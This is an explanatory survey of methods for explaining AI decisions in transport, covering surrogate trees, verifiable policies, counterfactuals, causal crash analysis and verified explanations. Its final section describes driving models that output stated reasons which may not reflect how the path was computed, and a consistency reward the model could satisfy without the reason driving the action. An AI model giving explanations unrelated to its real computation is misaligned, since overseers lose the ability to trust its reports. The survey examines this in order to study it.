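Ella-Lovise Rørvik trained a neural network to dock a vessel in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. She used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and a program adjusts it to earn more of a numerical reward. After about six million steps, the network could bring the vessel to its berth from up to 400 metres away. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2021) then built a surrogate for the network in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*.

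At each step the network receives nine numbers describing the vessel's position relative to the berth, its heading, its motion, the nearest obstacle and whether the vessel has hit anything. The network returns five control inputs: the force and angle of each of two rotating thrusters at the stern, and the sideways force of a thruster at the bow. The researchers used a linear model tree because these control inputs vary continuously, and a tree with one fixed decision per leaf would be too coarse. Each leaf of a linear model tree holds a formula for every control input, a weighted sum of the nine numbers plus a constant.

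They capped the number of leaves instead of the depth, so the tree could grow deeper where the manoeuvring was complicated. They also let early versions of the tree steer the simulated vessel and collected more data from the runs that went wrong. The finished tree had 681 leaves, and reaching a leaf took between 5 and 15 tests.

Over 1,000 runs from random starting points, the tree's average error was between 7.6% and 9.3% of each control's range. For one stern thruster, that meant errors of about 17 degrees in angle and 16 kilonewtons in force, out of a range of 170 kilonewtons. The researchers stopped each run at step 800, when the vessel had usually docked. The tree imitates the network well at the berth, so longer runs would have made the average error look better.

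The largest errors usually came early in a run, far from the harbour, where there is more room for error. When the tree steered the vessel, it hit something about 3% more often than the network did. In runs where only the tree failed, the two had typically behaved very similarly until then, and Gjærum and colleagues argue that the tree's explanations are still useful there. But the tree and the network differed most in runs where the network itself crashed, which are the runs an investigator would most want to explain. The researchers suggest that the tree may have been trained on too little data from those situations, or that the network never learned a proper strategy for them. They also suggest alerting a human overseer when the two disagree strongly. They did not test this, but it seems a good use for an imperfect surrogate because the alert does not depend on a correct explanation.

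Nobody can take in 681 leaves at once, but an engineer can read the tree in parts. A single decision involves one path of at most 15 tests and the formulas at its end, and any branch is a smaller tree that someone can study separately. The formula also gives each input a score:

I_f = w_f x_f / Σ |w_j x_j|

where x_f is the value of input f and w_f is its weight in the leaf. Suppose a leaf sets a thruster's force to 0.5 times the distance to the berth, minus 4 times the speed, plus 10. At a distance of 40 and a speed of 2.5, the distance contributes 20 and the speed −10, so their scores are 0.67 and −0.33. The calculation leaves out the constant and all the tests on the path to the leaf. If the vessel reached this leaf because an obstacle was close, the obstacle would still get no score.

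The tree is fast enough to run alongside the network and explain its actions in real time, whereas SHAP takes far more computation. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022), which builds on the docking work, treats this speed as required for explanations in live operation.

Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, improved the tree by fixing the order of its tests. The new tree tested position and heading first, then obstacles, then speed, to match the logic of a ship's guidance system. With 100 leaves, it had average errors of 1.8% to 2.7%, while a 467-leaf tree built the old way had errors of 3.8% to 7.8%. A new tree with 312 leaves did slightly better than the one with 100. The researchers concluded that accuracy alone should decide which tree to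 use, because even 100 leaves were too many for a person to grasp as a whole.

They also compared the paths, the rewards and the total force on the vessel, because looking at the error in each control separately can mislead. A thruster's angle makes no difference when its force is zero, and different thruster settings can produce the same total force. Small errors in several controls can also add up. The tree's output jumps when the vessel's state moves from one leaf to another, while the network's output does not.

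Gjærum and colleagues designed separate displays for two kinds of user. A developer, who works in a simulator without time pressure, gets plots of every input, action and score at each step, with shading where the tree and the network differ. A seafarer may have seconds to decide whether to take over, so the seafarer's display shows the thrusters' actions on a picture of the vessel and merges the scores into four: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. The researchers had not yet tested either display with users, so it is unknown whether the simpler one helps a seafarer intervene in time.

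### Trees that a computer can check

If a tree docked the vessel as well as the network, it could replace the network, and its explanations would then describe the model in control. The docking trees were not good enough for that. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) had already introduced a method for simpler tasks, VIPER, which trains a tree to replace a neural network so that software can prove properties of the tree's behaviour.

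VIPER works in rounds. The network controls the system in the first round, and the latest tree controls it in each later round. In every round, the software records the situations that arise, adds the action the network would have chosen in each, and trains a new tree on all the data so far. The tree's small mistakes lead to situations that the network would never have reached, so letting the tree take control adds those situations to the training data. At the end, the software keeps the best tree.

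VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake is costly. The weight of a situation s is

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total future reward if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the total if the system first takes action a. The difference is the cost of the worst available action. In the braking example, let that cost be 1 on a clear road and 100 when a pedestrian steps out. The 30 pedestrian cases then carry 3,000 of the 3,970 units of weight, and the surrogate that always keeps going drops from 97% agreement to 24%.

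Bastani and colleagues constructed a case in which the worse of two controllers scores higher on unweighted agreement with the network. It matches the network at every step except one but earns nothing, while the better controller differs at almost every step and earns nearly the full reward. Weighting also made the trees smaller. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, while a similar method without the weights needed 7,967.

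An engineer checks a tree by writing its tests and the system's equations of motion as logical formulas. A program called a solver then searches for any safe starting state that leads to an unsafe one. If it proves that none exists, the tree is safe under those equations, including in situations nobody has tested. For a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in trials, but the solver found a starting state near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball. The researchers added one test to the tree and used the solver to prove that the corrected tree never loses.

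The original network did not have this flaw. A surrogate may therefore have faults that the original lacks, and proving the surrogate safe does not prove the original safe. The proof is useful if the tree itself runs in the vehicle. Farooq and Iqbal left the networks in control of their drones, so they could offer only statistical evidence that their results applied to the networks.

Later work brought the approach closer to traffic. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that act together. *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) uses trees to predict where other drivers are heading at a junction or roundabout. The trees were trained directly on recorded traffic, not to imitate a black box. Their inputs include speed, distance to the vehicle in front, and whether a car is in the correct lane for an exit. The trees were about six tests deep on average. A solver could check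 statements about them, such as "a car in the correct lane for an exit has at least a given probability of taking it", and supply a counterexample when a statement was false.

A tree that a solver can check may still be unreadable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can trace which rules in a VIPER tree led to an action but cannot work through a large tree unaided. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that a deep tree can even be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Farooq and Iqbal use a computer to check the full trees, which contain about 1,800 tests each, and suggest that human auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

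### Rudin's case for readable models from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the use of surrogate models to explain high-stakes decisions. She argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user can't tell which. Engineers looking for a fault also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

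Running both models side by side, as in the docking study, answers part of this objection, because an engineer can see when their outputs differ and discard the explanation. But Rudin also points out that two models can give the same output for different reasons. Suppose a classifier recognises stop signs by the trees behind them, and every test photograph of a stop sign shows an octagon in front of trees. A surrogate with the rule "octagon means stop sign" could agree with the classifier on every photograph, a fidelity of 100%, without showing that the classifier relies on the trees.

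Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can read in the first place. One way to build such a model is to minimise

(1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] + λ · size(f)

The sum counts the model's errors on n training examples, yᵢ is the correct answer for example i, and size(f) is the number of rules. The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. This is a problem in safety work, because a rule for a danger that arises in 0.1% of cases would be dropped unless the engineer gave those cases extra weight, as VIPER does.

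Generalised additive models are another readable type, and the International Transport Forum names them as an example of explainability by design that need not cost accuracy. They have the form

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that the model learns for one input. In a collision-warning model, one curve might show how the risk rises with speed and another how it falls with distance. An engineer can plot every curve and see the entire model. Unlike a partial dependence plot, the curve for speed is the calculation itself and not an average over cases. The basic form can't represent a wet road that matters more at high speed, so extended versions add terms for selected pairs of inputs.

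### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns such as age or temperature. The evidence comes mostly from outside transport. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, has more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules did about as well on data from one Florida county. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained more from understanding its models, which helped it find and correct mistakes in the data.

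Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that an accurate simple model exists. A limited dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular task, and finding one can take a lot of computation and expert time.

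The results in transport are mixed. Brewitt and colleagues' model matched a neural network's accuracy at two of four sites and fell slightly short at the others, perhaps because the network could use details of the vehicles' movements that the researchers had left out of their model's inputs. The docking trees crashed more often than the network, but this isn't a fair test of Rudin's claim, because the researchers trained the trees to copy the network rather than to dock well, and used a step-by-step method of the kind Rudin criticises for producing needlessly large trees. In 2019 the Forum thought that simpler models might not always be less accurate, and that any loss of accuracy might disappear as techniques improved.

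Rudin proposed putting the burden of proof on developers. For certain high-stakes decisions, a law would forbid a black box if a readable model performed equally well. A weaker version would only require developers to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. The weaker version would suit transport better for now, because it would produce the missing comparisons between black boxes and readable models.

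### Explanation logs

A developer can also keep a complex model and build in a way to explain its results. The International Transport Forum describes systems that produce an explanation with each result, or at least a log from which an auditor can reconstruct one. The developer has to decide in advance what to record. The Forum's suggestions include a measure of confidence that the system is working as designed, and enough data to check that it treats similar cases alike. To guard against tampering, the system could send the log straight to a regulator or another trusted party, or store a cryptographic fingerprint of it in a shared ledger.

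These safeguards protect only the record, however. If the system's explanation was unfaithful when it was made, the log will preserve the error perfectly.

### How far readable models reach in camera-based driving

The trees in these studies all take a short list of meaningful quantities as input. Even VIPER's Pong tree used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, although the network it was trained to imitate worked from images. A vehicle's camera produces millions of pixel values, and no readable rule about individual pixels would identify a pedestrian.

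For images, Rudin proposes a neural network with a readable last stage. During training, the network picks out typical parts of objects, such as the head of a particular species of bird. It classifies a new picture by how closely parts of the picture resemble those examples, and it can display the matching parts. According to Rudin, such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. However, they classify single objects, a much smaller task than driving. The network also still learns its own measure of resemblance, so an engineer can see that two patches matched but not always why.

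In 2026 the more common proposal for vehicles is to divide the work between a neural network and a readable model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that a neural network could interpret the scene while a decision tree acts as a safety layer for path planning, so that auditors could verify why a car braked or swerved. The paper demonstrates its tree on a much simpler control task and acknowledges that scaling up is a significant challenge. The design also requires the network to give the tree an explicit list of objects, which an end-to-end planner need not produce. If the network misses a pedestrian, an auditor who checks every rule in the tree will learn only that the car kept going because no pedestrian was on the list.

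## What would have had to be different for the decision to change?

Attributions and surrogate models describe the decision an algorithm made. After a crash, investigators also want to know what would have prevented it. Perhaps the car would have braked if the street had been brighter, or if a parked van had stood ten metres further on. To find out, they have to determine what the algorithm would have done in a situation that never occurred.

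### Pearl's three levels

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Take an automated car that sometimes brakes late for pedestrians:

- Association concerns what tends to occur together. Suppose the driving logs show more late braking when the headlights are on. Anyone who learns that a car's headlights were on should then expect late braking more often. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x.
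- Intervention concerns the effect of an action. Would switching the headlights off reduce late braking? The logs can't settle this. Headlights are on mainly at night, when pedestrians are hard to see, and switching them off would probably make things worse. The notation is P(y | do(x)), and engineers could estimate it by setting the headlights at random on a test track.
- A counterfactual concerns one past event. One evening, a car with its headlights off braked late. Would it have braked in time with them on? Pearl writes P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability of y had x been the case, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

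No amount of information from one level can answer a question on a higher one. The test track gives an average over many trials, but on the evening in question the pedestrian may have stepped out from behind a van, in which case headlights would have made no difference. Pearl compares this to medicine, where researchers can't observe how patients who received a drug would have fared without it.

Pearl places most machine learning on the first level, association. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP also rests on association, since it fills in missing inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. An engineer who argues in a safety case that a software change will prevent a repeat of a crash makes a claim about intervention, the second level.

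Unlike doctors, engineers can observe a counterfactual outcome directly, by running a recorded image through the same model again with one thing changed or by rerunning a crash in a simulator. The result holds for the model or the simulated street. Whether it holds for the real street depends on how closely the simulator matches it.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by the smallest change to the input that would have changed the outcome. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. The explanation contains only an input and an output, so the bank can give it without revealing how its model works.

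The calculation resembles training in reverse. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the model's numbers, while this search keeps the numbers fixed and adjusts the input:

argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, f is the model and y′ is the output the user asks about. The first term is large when the model's output for x′ is far from y′, and the second measures the distance between x′ and x. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can get stuck in a local minimum, the software runs it from several random starting points. The different results can serve as alternative explanations.

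Suppose a driving model brakes for a pedestrian when its risk score reaches 0.5. The score rises by 0.01 for each metre nearer the pedestrian is and by 0.02 for each extra km/h of the car's speed. With the pedestrian 40 metres away and the car doing 50 km/h, the score is 0.3 and the car keeps going. The car would have braked if the pedestrian had been 20 metres away, or if it had been doing 60 km/h.

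Which of these is the smaller change depends on the distance function d. If d adds up the raw changes, the speed change is smaller, because 10 is less than 20. If d first divides each change by the amount that input usually varies, say 40 metres and 10 km/h, the distance change is smaller, at 0.5 compared with 1. Using straight-line distance on the raw numbers would change both inputs a little, to 36 metres and 58 km/h. Wachter and colleagues favour adding up the changes when people have to read the result, because this tends to alter few inputs.

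They ran into the scaling problem with a model that predicts law students' first-year marks. The search changed earlier grades far more readily than entrance exam scores because grades have a narrower range. It also produced values such as −0.65 and 2.02 for race, which was coded as 0 or 1 in the data. They fixed the first problem by scaling the inputs and the second by running the search separately for each permitted value.

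The search also treats the inputs as independent. A car that had been driving 10 km/h faster would have been somewhere else at that moment, so "60 km/h at the same distance" may describe a different encounter. Wachter and colleagues left out causal models because they are hard to build and aren't needed to check a decision for incorrect data. They thought experts choosing an intervention might need one, and a crash investigator is such an expert.

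With images, the harder task is keeping the altered input realistic. An image has so many pixels that changing each one by too little for a person to notice can change the classifier's label from "stop sign" to something else. Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation, and Wachter and colleagues point out that it is also a counterfactual. But it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know whether the classifier depends on the trees behind the sign. A useful counterfactual would show the same sign on the same street without the trees.

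Wachter and colleagues suggested, informally, that the altered images fool classifiers because they lie slightly outside the space of real images. The changed input therefore has to be possible as well as close to the original. They concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for natural images until researchers could better describe which images are possible.

### Which obstacles caused a crash

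Engineers can avoid this problem by altering the scene instead of the pixels. If an engineer moves an obstacle in a simulator and regenerates the sensor readings, every reading comes from a scene that could exist, at least in the simulated world.

The engineer still needs a definition of cause. Under the obvious definition, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This definition fails when several things would each have been enough to produce B. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. If either match was enough, the forest would have burned without the first arsonist, and also without the second, so by this definition neither caused the fire. The paper uses a theory called actual causality, which counts both arsonists as causes.

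They applied the theory to a simulated car that a neural network steers past obstacles on a track, which required some precautions. An obstacle at the end of the track cannot explain a crash near the start if the car's sensors never reached it. When an obstacle is removed, the car may hit something else, so they compared crashes by which obstacle the car hit, not just by whether it crashed. The shape of the track stays the same throughout, so it is an unstated part of every explanation.

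This first study looked only for sets of obstacles that reproduce a crash. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, added sets whose removal prevents it:

- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track.
- A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene stops that crash from happening.

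"Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set has the same effect. A crash can have several explanations of each kind.

In the main example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, so they form a sufficient explanation. The car still crashes if obstacle 3 is removed, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. An engineer who saw only the first explanation might miss this. Obstacles 1 and 3 are like the two arsonists, since either one is enough when combined with 5 and 6. Removing both prevents the crash, so together they form a necessary explanation, although they don't cause it when they are the only obstacles on the track. Removing obstacle 6 also prevents the crash, but only because it is the obstacle the car hits.

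Obstacle 5 belongs to both sufficient sets, so removing it might help too. Only another simulation could show whether it would, because removing any obstacle can change the car's path past all the others.

The two kinds of explanation have different uses. A developer who wants more examples of a rare crash can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 where they are, vary everything else and look for scenes where the system fails in the same way. To find out what would have prevented the crash, the developer has to use the necessary explanation. There is no general way to deduce one kind from the other.

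### Finding the explanation without trying everything

A scene with 19 obstacles has 524,288 possible subsets, and testing each one takes a simulation run. Yaacov and colleagues narrow the search by estimating each obstacle's degree of responsibility:

responsibility of obstacle i = 1 / (size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains i)

An obstacle that belongs to no necessary explanation scores zero. In the example, obstacle 6 scores 1, and obstacles 1 and 3 score 1/2 each. Calculating the exact scores would be as hard as the original problem, so the software estimates them:

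1. It removes random groups of obstacles from the scene, 50 times in the main tests, and simulates each result.
2. It keeps the groups whose removal changed the outcome and discards any that contain a smaller such group.
3. It gives each obstacle a score of one divided by the size of the smallest remaining group it belongs to.
4. Starting from the full scene, it removes the highest-scoring obstacle, then the top two, then the top three, until the original crash no longer happens.
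5. It searches within that set for the smallest part that still prevents the crash.

Poor estimates slow the search but do not invalidate the answer, because step 4 will eventually remove every obstacle if necessary. But the method assumes that the car can get round an empty track.

The researchers tested the method on 1,500 crashes with 15 to 19 obstacles each. They used 12 tracks in LiteRacer, a simple simulator, and three in MetaDrive, a more realistic one, each with its own neural network driving the car. They did not let the search remove the obstacle the car had hit. For comparison, they also ran an exhaustive search, which tried each obstacle alone, then every pair, and so on until it found an answer.

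The guided search needed fewer runs for every combination of track and number of obstacles, but the reduction ranged from 5% to 78%. On MetaDrive's curved road with 19 obstacles, it took 324 runs instead of 340, so estimating responsibility used up most of the runs it saved. In the earlier study, the number of random samples also mattered. For sufficient explanations in scenes with 15 obstacles, the median was 1,152 runs for the exhaustive search and 399 for a guided search with 200 samples. With only 100 samples, the guided search took 1,261 runs, more than the exhaustive search.

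A necessary explanation identifies which obstacles matter but not where they should have been. Yaacov and colleagues therefore used a third of the simulation budget to find necessary explanations. They used the rest to move only the obstacles these identified, at random, until they had a similar scene in which the car got through. They compared this with moving obstacles without such guidance and with DeCaF, an existing method that learns from earlier runs which scenes are likely to pass.

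With 100 runs per crash, their method found a passing scene for 80% of the 300 MetaDrive crashes, compared with 57% for random search and 47% for DeCaF. Their method and random search both succeeded every time on the LiteRacer crashes, which were too easy to show a difference between them.

The more useful difference may be in how much of the scene had to change, because a scene in which everything has moved gives an engineer little idea of what went wrong. With 400 runs, the new method found scenes closer to the original than DeCaF and random search did in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, counting only the crashes that all three methods solved. On a long, narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, the average change was 0.34, measured relative to the track, compared with 0.62 for DeCaF and 1.43 for random search. The new method took about as long as random search.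 On the short version of that track, both averaged 8 minutes per crash, while DeCaF averaged 15.

All of these obstacles are stationary, and the simulated car always behaves the same way in the same scene. The method also assumes that removing one obstacle leaves the others where they were. In traffic, removing one car would change what the drivers behind it do, so investigators would need a richer model of the scene.

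Another simplification is to treat each obstacle as either present or absent. An obstacle that had to move half a metre to prevent the crash then counts the same as one that had to disappear. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) instead describe each obstacle by its coordinates and include how far it has to move when they calculate responsibility. In tests on two driving simulators, this guided the search better than the present-or-absent version.

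### Explanations with a proof

Simulation tests one scene at a time. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 cause the crash on an otherwise empty track, but an additional obstacle elsewhere might cause the car to avoid the crash. Logic-based explanations can cover infinitely many alternatives at once, but so far only for a single neural network rather than a whole drive. Producing them involves expressing the network as mathematical constraints and using a solver, much as VIPER's developers did to check their decision trees.

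The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) distinguishes abductive explanations, which answer "why?", from contrastive ones, which answer "why not?". An abductive explanation is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output. Marques-Silva objects that methods without this guarantee can give explanations that fit opposite decisions, and cites an explanation that was consistent with both approving and declining a bank loan.

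Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, applied the idea to images. Their explanation is a set of pixels A such that, if those pixels stay fixed, no permitted change to the remaining pixels B can alter the output:

for every x′_B: ‖x_B − x′_B‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

The value ε limits how far each of the other pixels may change, and δ is the change in output that the user will tolerate, which is zero for a label. The set must also be minimal, so that releasing any one of its pixels would allow the output to change.

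VeriX builds the set by going through the pixels one by one. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an image of nine pixels:

1. The solver checks whether any change to pixel 1, up to ε, can alter the output. It proves that none can, so pixel 1 is irrelevant.
2. It then lets pixels 1 and 2 vary together, and after that pixels 1, 2 and 3. The output still can't change, so all three are irrelevant.
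3. When pixel 4 may vary as well, the solver finds an image with a different output. Pixel 4 therefore joins the explanation and stays fixed from then on.
4. The same happens with pixels 5 and 8, while pixels 6, 7 and 9 turn out to be irrelevant. The explanation is pixels 4, 5 and 8.

Each failed check also produces a counterfactual without extra computation, because the solver has already found an altered image that changes the decision. Running the checks in a different order can lead to a different minimal set. VeriX starts with the pixels that have the least effect on the network's output when altered individually, which usually leaves a smaller explanation than a random order.

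In one test case, a camera on the right wing of a taxiing aircraft films the taxiway, software reduces the picture to 27 by 54 grey pixels, and a network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline. With ε at 5%, the explanations consisted mainly of pixels along the painted lines, as one would hope. Some also included the bottom middle of the picture, where there was no line. This makes sense, because a centreline there would have meant a different position, so the network's estimate has to depend on its absence.

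An explanation of this kind guarantees that the output is stable, not that it is correct. VeriX explains wrong estimates in the same way as correct ones. In one of the pictures, the network estimated that the aircraft was 1.55 metres from the centreline, when it was 1.75.

For traffic signs, the explanations mostly covered the contents of the sign, such as the arrow in "keep right" or the number in "50 mph". Wu and colleagues compared them with explanations from Anchors, a later method from LIME's developers that looks for parts of an image that almost guarantee its label. They overlaid the parts that Anchors had selected on other pictures, 1,000 times per image. The label stayed the same every time for only 15 of 100 explanations. In one case, a "keep right" sign with a new background was classified as "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

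However, the comparison favors VeriX, because its guarantee for traffic signs covered changes of only up to 0.5% per pixel, or about one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels, while the test of Anchors replaced whole backgrounds. Proving that 0.5% changes to the trees behind a stop sign don't affect the classification would not show that the classifier still works on a street without trees. Raising the limit ε makes the guarantee more meaningful, but it also enlarges the explanation until it includes nearly the whole picture.

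### The cost of a proof

VeriX runs one check per pixel, and each check is an NP-complete problem for the networks it handles, so no known method solves every case quickly. An explanation of a traffic sign took 854 seconds on average, compared with 26 for Anchors and 8 for LIME. Wu and colleagues also tried a faster solver that sometimes returns "unknown". The guarantee still holds, because VeriX keeps any pixel with that result in the explanation, but the explanation may be larger than necessary.

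In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) sped up the process by checking pixels in batches. If a whole batch is irrelevant, one check replaces many. Otherwise, the software splits the batch in half and tries again. They also found a better order for checking the pixels. For one traffic-sign network, the average time fell from 1,898 to 251 seconds and the average explanation from 569 to 356 pixels.

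They noticed that explanations tend to be larger when the network is wrong, and used this to predict errors. On traffic signs, a simple classifier that combined the size of the explanation with the network's confidence could tell correct from incorrect labels 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is too weak to rely on alone, and four minutes is far too long for a warning in a moving car, but it could help engineers decide which test images to examine first.

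Newer methods can explain larger networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that explaining an image takes about an hour for networks with tens of millions of parameters, provided that developers trained them to be easy to verify. The method works only on piecewise-linear networks, and extending it to other designs depends on progress in verification. *FAME* (2026) uses approximate bounds to discard many irrelevant inputs at once, and produced explanations for a residual network that exact methods cannot handle. The bounds become looser as networks get deeper, so the explanations end up further from the smallest possible. For now, an engineer could use these methods on a sign classifier or a taxiing aid, but not on an end-to-end planner that takes input from several cameras.

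### Tracing a decision back to training

A driving agent's decision also depends on its training. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) asked which past mistakes an agent would have had to avoid to act differently now. They chose an agent simple enough that they could answer the question exactly. It learns by reinforcement and stores what it learns in a table instead of a neural network. Each row is a situation described by seven rough features, including the car's speed and the gap to the nearest object. Each column is one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. Each entry estimates the future reward for taking that action in that situation, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate.

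During training, every step updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The factor γ reduces the value of later rewards, and α sets the size of the update. The researchers logged every step, so they could replay the log to rebuild the table exactly, and then rebuild it with some steps changed.

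They labelled a step a bad experience if something unsafe happened, such as a collision, a departure from the road or a failure to yield to a pedestrian. One replay skipped all bad experiences. Another kept them but removed their penalties, to separate the effect of the event from the effect of the penalty.

The researchers tested the agents in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The original agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, while neither altered version reached it from any. The bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in that stage of training, and the researchers did not try removing the same number of ordinary ones, so some of the drop in performance may come from the amount of training removed. In three earlier, simpler stages, such as driving on a straight road, the altered agents did about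 as well as the original.

The explanations of single decisions are more informative. Irfan and colleagues examined 47 situations that came shortly before an altered agent failed and in which the original agent would have acted differently. For each, they looked for the smallest group of bad experiences that, if removed or stripped of their penalties, would make the original agent choose the failing action. They found such a group in 46 of the 47 situations, and in 25 of them it was a single experience.

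In one situation, the original agent steered left and braked, while an altered one accelerated straight ahead and left the road. The search traced the difference to episode 435 of training, in which the agent had accelerated straight ahead in the same situation and gone off the road. Steering left and braking scored 6.14 points higher than accelerating straight ahead with that experience in the log, but 1.49 points lower without it. Removing only the penalty from the experience still left steering left and braking 0.48 points ahead. Most of the agent's preference therefore came from the penalty, and a smaller part from the way the episode ended.

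As a check, the researchers removed equal numbers of bad experiences from elsewhere in the log. This never changed the decision, as expected with a table, where most entries don't affect each other. Removing ordinary experiences of the failing action in the same situation changed 6 of the 26 decisions they could test, so mistakes were not always the whole explanation. They also handed control from a failing agent to the original one at the moment in question. The original recovered in three of nine runs, but in none when the experiences that explained its decision were removed. In the other six runs, the handover came too late to save the car.

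Many of the agent's choices were close to ties, which may be one reason such small groups could reverse them. Replaying an edited log also differs from training again, because an agent that had never left the road in episode 435 would have had different experiences afterwards. Exact results also depend on the agent's use of a table. In a neural network, each update changes numbers that affect many situations at once, so researchers would have to estimate the influence of one experience and then check the estimate's accuracy.

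## Can a driving model state its own reasons?

Attribution, surrogate and counterfactual methods analyse a model from outside. Some newer driving models instead output a sentence with each planned path, such as "slow down because the car ahead is braking". They are known as vision-language-action models because they take in camera images and text and output driving actions. The sentence is easier to read than a heatmap and is ready when the car acts, while some attribution maps take minutes to compute. But the sentence may be unrelated to how the model computed the path.

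### How the model produces a sentence and a path

The chip company NVIDIA describes one such model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). It works in three steps:

1. Software converts the images from several cameras, and the car's recent motion, into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. A language model that also handles images generates the reason one token at a time. Each token depends on the images and on the words so far.
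3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a series of accelerations and curvatures. These define the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds.

In probability notation, the model computes

π(reason, path | images) = π(reason | images) · π(path | reason, images)

The last factor contains both the reason and the images, so the action expert can use the reason, but the formula does not require it to. It could compute the path from the images alone.

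Other models connect the stated reason and the planned path differently. AutoVLA generates the reason and then the path as a single sequence of tokens. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, and its planner receives a compressed summary instead of the text. *ORION* (2025) reports that the planned path follows the stated reasoning, and illustrates this with examples from a simulator. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes designs in which the text and the path come from the same visual features but the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text. Long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, so developers have a practical motive to bypass it.

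NVIDIA has tested Alpamayo-R1 in a car on city streets, where it took 99 milliseconds per decision. AutoVLA and ORION are research models. Researchers can download all three, and NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 1.5. They ran the tests of stated reasons described below on recorded drives or in simulators.

### Where the reasons come from

A model has to learn what counts as a good reason. For Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA selected 20-second clips in which a human driver made a clear decision, and marked a moment about half a second before the car's behaviour changed. Annotators watched only the two seconds before that moment and listed what might matter, such as a red light or a stopped car. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list, and wrote a sentence linking the decision to its causes. This order stopped them from citing events the model could not yet have seen.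 GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, labelled further clips in much the same way.

The model first learned to imitate these sentences and the drivers' paths. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward. For the first, another AI model graded each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the annotated one. For the second, a set of rules gave one point if the behaviour described in the reason matched the path, and none otherwise. The third was higher if the path stayed close to the human driver's, avoided collisions and was smooth. According to NVIDIA, this stage raised the grades for reasoning by 45% and the consistency between reason and path by 37%. The finished model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that output only a path.

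None of these scores measures whether the reason caused the path. The training sentences record why an annotator thinks a human driver braked, so a high grade means the model gives the reason an annotator would give. The consistency reward requires only that the sentence and path match, which the model could achieve by using the images to compute each one independently.

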